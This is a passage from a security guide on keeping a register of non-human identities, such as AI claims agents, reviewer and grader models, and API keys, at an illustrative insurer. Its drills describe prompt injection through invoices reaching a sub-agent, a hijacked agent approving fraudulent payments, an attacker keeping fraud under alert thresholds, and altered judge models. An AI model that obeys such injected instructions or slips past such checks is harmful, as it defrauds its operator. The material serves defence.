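| Sub-agent | Head of household claims | The same adjuster, through the claims agent | Narrower token; 2 minutes | Read one policy |
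| Reviewer model | Head of payment control | The insurer | Signing key in a separate service; 90 days | Approve any payment the agent requests, up to £500 |
| Grader | Head of quality | The managers who set the agent's limit | Service-account token; 1 hour each night | Read finished claims and write scores that can raise the limit to £1,000 |

| Identity | Untrusted material it reads | Who may change its instructions | Who checks it | Log | How to disable it |
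|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster | Letters and invoices | Her team leader | Team leader, by sampling | Sign-in and claims logs | Close her account and end her sessions |
| Web application | Invoices | Its developers, after a colleague's review | Adjusters who read the summaries | Model provider's usage records | Revoke the key |
| Claims agent | Invoices and their summaries | Its developers, with the owner's approval | Reviewer before payment, grader afterwards | Policy database and payment service | Disable its directory entry |
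| Sub-agent | Requests from the claims agent | Its developers; the claims agent writes each task | Policy database, which enforces the token | Policy database | Disable it together with the claims agent |
| Reviewer model | None directly; the payment service sends it checked facts | Payment control team | The same team, with planted bad requests | Signing service | Make the payment service refuse its signature |
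| Grader | Claim records, including text from invoices | Quality team | Experienced adjusters, who grade some of the same claims | Score store that keeps old versions | Suspend its account and freeze the limit |

For the two judges, the authority field includes what happens after a verdict, because their permissions alone understate their power.

The sub-agent opens only the insurer's own policies, but it still reads untrusted material because the claims agent writes the sub-agent's tasks after reading an invoice. A hidden instruction in the invoice could reach the sub-agent through those tasks.

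Some problems are visible only when someone compares the entries in a column. For example, if the head of household claims owned both the agent and the reviewer, she could weaken the check on her own department's payments. The six rows also leave out the payment service, the authorisation server and the signing service, which each need a row like the web application's. If the agent began to work through a queue overnight, it would need a second row, because it would no longer be acting for an adjuster.

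### Finding identities that nobody registered

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) suggests that many companies would leave some agents out of their register. It drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered AI agents they had not known about, yet 68% said they were highly confident that they could see their agents. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half of them reported both. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells products for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The press release claims that 82% of companies "have" unknown agents, but respondents were reporting agents they had already found.

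The insurer can search four sources, and each has its own blind spots.

Access logs are the best starting point, because most identities must authenticate before they can act. A search of the logs misses any identity that was idle during the period searched, and any agent that runs in an employee's session and so appears under the employee's name. Browser plug-ins are even harder to find, because many have broad access and no identity of their own, as Kalyanasundaram observes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (2026).

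The list of OAuth grants shows which outside applications employees have connected and what each can reach. Drift's customers could have found Drift on their lists. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity company Orchid, describes a typical agent for new employees. It connects to payroll, ticketing and other systems, and each connection uses an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or a borrowed human account. The list of grants would show only the OAuth tokens.

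Model bills can reveal an agent that no other department knows about. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) announced in April that customers can split their Bedrock costs by the user or role that called the model, so an unfamiliar role with a large bill is worth investigating. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* can break down model usage by key and by minute, hour or day. But it breaks down costs only by day and by workspace or description, so two keys in one workspace may appear together.

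Bills have large gaps too. Many companies route model calls through a gateway, a shared program that checks each user and then calls the model under one role. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock inference cost granularity based on IAM* warns that all users then appear on the bill as a single identity. Bills also omit identities that make no model calls and agents that come with another vendor's subscription. In the alliance's survey, 40% of respondents named software with built-in automation as a place where unknown agents turn up.

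Code repositories contain keys that developers have pasted into programs. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* describes one tool that searches for existing secrets and another that blocks new ones from entering a repository. But according to GitGuardian, which sells such tools, about 28% of leaks occur only outside repositories, often in collaboration software. For 46% of the critical leaked secrets, scanners also have no way to test whether the secret still works, so a team that investigates only confirmed live keys will ignore them. A key in a program proves that an identity exists but doesn't show who uses it now.

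The overlap between two sources gives a rough idea of how many identities remain hidden. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose the logs reveal 40 identities and the repositories 30, with 20 on both lists:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The insurer has found 50 different identities, so about 10 are still missing. The formula assumes that an identity's presence in one source doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. An agent that uses an adjuster's login is probably absent from both, so the true number of missing identities is likely higher.

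The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) describes a routine for the search. The company lists every system that manages accounts, lists the accounts in each, and compares them with its inventory at least once a quarter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries helped write, also recommends refusing any agent or key that is not in the register. An unregistered agent would then stop working, and its user would soon complain. Refusal works only on systems that consult the register, and a typing error could halt genuine claims. The insurer should therefore spend a few weeks logging the requests it would have refused before it starts refusing them.

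### Three drills

A drill tests whether the register is good enough to use in an emergency. Staff pick an identity, assume it has been compromised, and use its row to work out what an attacker could reach, how long the response would take and which earlier decisions they could no longer trust. The figures here are again illustrative and assume that the agent handles 60 claims in an eight-hour working day and pays 42 of them.

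**A stolen application key.** Someone copies the web application's key from a code repository. The key should work only from the insurer's servers, but the drill assumes that someone switched off that restriction during a server move. An automatic check compares each hour's usage with the normal level, so staff may need 60 minutes to notice and another 30 to revoke the key. At the maximum rate, the thief could make:

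30 calls a minute × 90 minutes = 2,700 calls

At 2p each, they would cost £54. If the insurer relied on a daily cost report, the thief could use the whole £100 allowance before anyone looked. No past claims need rechecking, because the thief cannot change the summaries the application received. That holds only if the key gives access to nothing else, such as invoices stored with the model provider. The drill is a good time to check whether it does.

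**A hijacked agent.** The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent. The attacker gains the agent's excessive permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

In the insurer's version, the attacker compromises the tool that the claims agent uses to read invoices, and four working days pass before an adjuster questions a payment. The agent handled 240 claims in that time. Its delegated tokens allowed three actions on each, so the attacker could have caused up to 720 actions. The £500 limit alone would permit losses of £120,000, but the daily cap reduces this to £60,000. Disabling the agent takes 10 minutes, and its last tokens expire within another 5. Staff must then recheck all 240 claims, because they cannot tell from the logs which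 decisions were the attacker's.

An alert on the number of payments might have shortened the four days. If 42 of 60 is normal, the standard deviation is:

√(60 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 3.5 claims

A day with 57 payments would be more than four standard deviations above normal, and staff could investigate that evening, with 60 claims to recheck instead of 240. A careful attacker would avoid detection by keeping to two or three false claims a day. The attacker would also need policyholders who take part in the fraud, because the tokens allow payment only into accounts already on policies.

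**An altered reviewer or grader.** Someone deletes the line that tells the reviewer to refuse a second payment for the same damage. Staff send the reviewer two bad requests a day as a test, and the payment service discards any approvals that result. If the altered reviewer wrongly approves each one with a probability of 30%, the chance that staff see at least one mistake within five days is:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

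By then it has approved up to 210 real payments, all of which need rechecking. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends cryptographic integrity checks on an agent's task definitions. The insurer could do the same for the reviewer by calculating a fingerprint of its instructions every hour and comparing it with the approved one. Staff would learn of a change within an hour, could stop the reviewer in another 15 minutes, and could then restore the last approved version. At just over 5 payments an hour, they would have about 7 to recheck. The check would not detect a bad change that someone had approved, or a new model that the provider installed under the old name.

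An altered grader can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose it scores 20 claims a night and passes too many. After 20 nights it has scored the 400 claims that the managers require, and they raise the agent's limit to £1,000. Ten working days later, adjusters grade some of the same claims and discover the error. The insurer must then replace 600 scores and reverse the decision to raise the limit. If 4 payments a day exceeded £500 during those ten days, it must also recheck 40 payments.

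| Drill | Within reach | Time to notice | Time to revoke | Past decisions to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen application key | 2,700 model calls | 1 hour | 30 minutes | None |
| Hijacked claims agent | 720 actions on 240 claims | 4 working days | 15 minutes | 240 claims |
| Altered reviewer | 210 approvals | 5 working days | 15 minutes | 210 payments |
| Altered grader | 600 scores and the payment limit | 30 working days | 15 minutes | 600 scores, 1 change of limit, 40 payments |

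The stolen key permits the most actions and leaves nothing to recheck, while the grader cannot touch a claim and causes the longest clean-up.

Revocation is quick in all four cases because each row names an owner and a way to disable the identity. Without those, a credential may keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested credentials that the company had confirmed valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The recheck counts also depend on logs that the agent cannot edit, which the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends.

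### Testing the fields

The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for non-human identities (NHIs) in 2025. Skverer (2025) explains in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that contributors from five security companies used breach data and their own experience to rank the risks by how easily attackers could exploit them, how much damage they could do, how common they were and how hard they were to detect. The contributors' employers sell products in this field, so the ranking is best read as expert opinion from people with a commercial interest. The list is still useful for checking whether the register has the right fields.

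| OWASP risk | Register field that would reveal it | What the register lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improper offboarding | Owner; how to disable it | Purpose and date of last review |
| 2. Secret leakage | Credential | Where the insurer stores it |
| 3. Vulnerable third parties | Greatest authority | Name of the outside supplier |
| 4. Insecure authentication | Credential | Nothing |
| 5. Excessive privileges | Greatest authority | The permissions it really uses |
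| 6. Insecure cloud deployment | Who may change its instructions | A row for the system that installs new software |
| 7. Long-lived secrets | Credential lifetime | Nothing |
| 8. Poor separation of environments | None | Whether it belongs to testing or live work |
| 9. Reuse of one identity | Credential | A number that shows when two rows share one |
| 10. Human use of a non-human identity | Log | Whether a person can sign in with it |

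Purpose and review date are the hardest omissions to justify. CIS asks for only three things in an inventory of service accounts: the department that owns the account, its purpose and a review date. The nine fields include only the owner. Katmor's inventory also lists purpose beside owner. Without a stated purpose, nobody can judge whether an agent's permissions are excessive.

The environment field is worth adding because of the Midnight Blizzard group's attack on Microsoft, in which an application meant for testing had high privileges in live systems, according to The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025). A supplier field would let the insurer find every affected row after a breach like Salesloft's. The insurer can get most of the other missing details from its logs and secret store when it needs them.

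Practitioners who write about agents suggest further fields. *Building an Agentic Enterprise* recommends a backup for the named owner, an identifier that stays the same when the name changes, and fingerprints of the model and its instructions. The altered-reviewer drill depends on those fingerprints. Adding purpose, review date, environment, supplier, backup owner and version fingerprint would bring the insurer's register to 15 fields.

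None of OWASP's ten risks, however, concerns an identity with suitable permissions that follows a hidden instruction. A reviewer with a narrow, short-lived credential would pass all ten tests even after someone had rewritten its rules. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, includes hijacked goals and poisoned memory, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025). The register has fields for untrusted material and for who may change an identity's instructions because of those risks. It also has a field for who checks each identity, mainly because of the judges.

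### What the register costs, and where to start

Suppose the insurer finds 60 identities. If each full row takes two hours to research and half an hour to review each quarter, the register takes 120 hours to build and another 120 hours a year to review. NHIMG believes this work costs less than losing track of an agent, but it gives no figures for either.

The register's benefit is also indirect. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that an inventory alone leaves a company as exposed as before, because it changes no permissions and soon becomes outdated. But a company needs to know a credential exists before it can reduce that credential's permissions. In the reviewer drill, the hourly fingerprint check cut the number of payments to recheck from 210 to 7. The register contributed the approved fingerprint and the name of the person to call.

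The insurer can reduce the cost by giving full rows only to identities that can pay, approve, change records or influence someone else's limit. If there are 12 of these and the other 48 get short entries that take 20 minutes each, building the register takes:

12 × 2 hours + 48 × 20 minutes = 40 hours

It should also restrict who can read the register, because an intruder could use the register as a map. It should never store credentials in the register.

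A small organisation might begin by recording the four facts that NHIMG considers most valuable: what the system is, who owns it, which identities it can use and what it can reach. It should also record how to disable the system, so that whoever notices a problem can do so at once.
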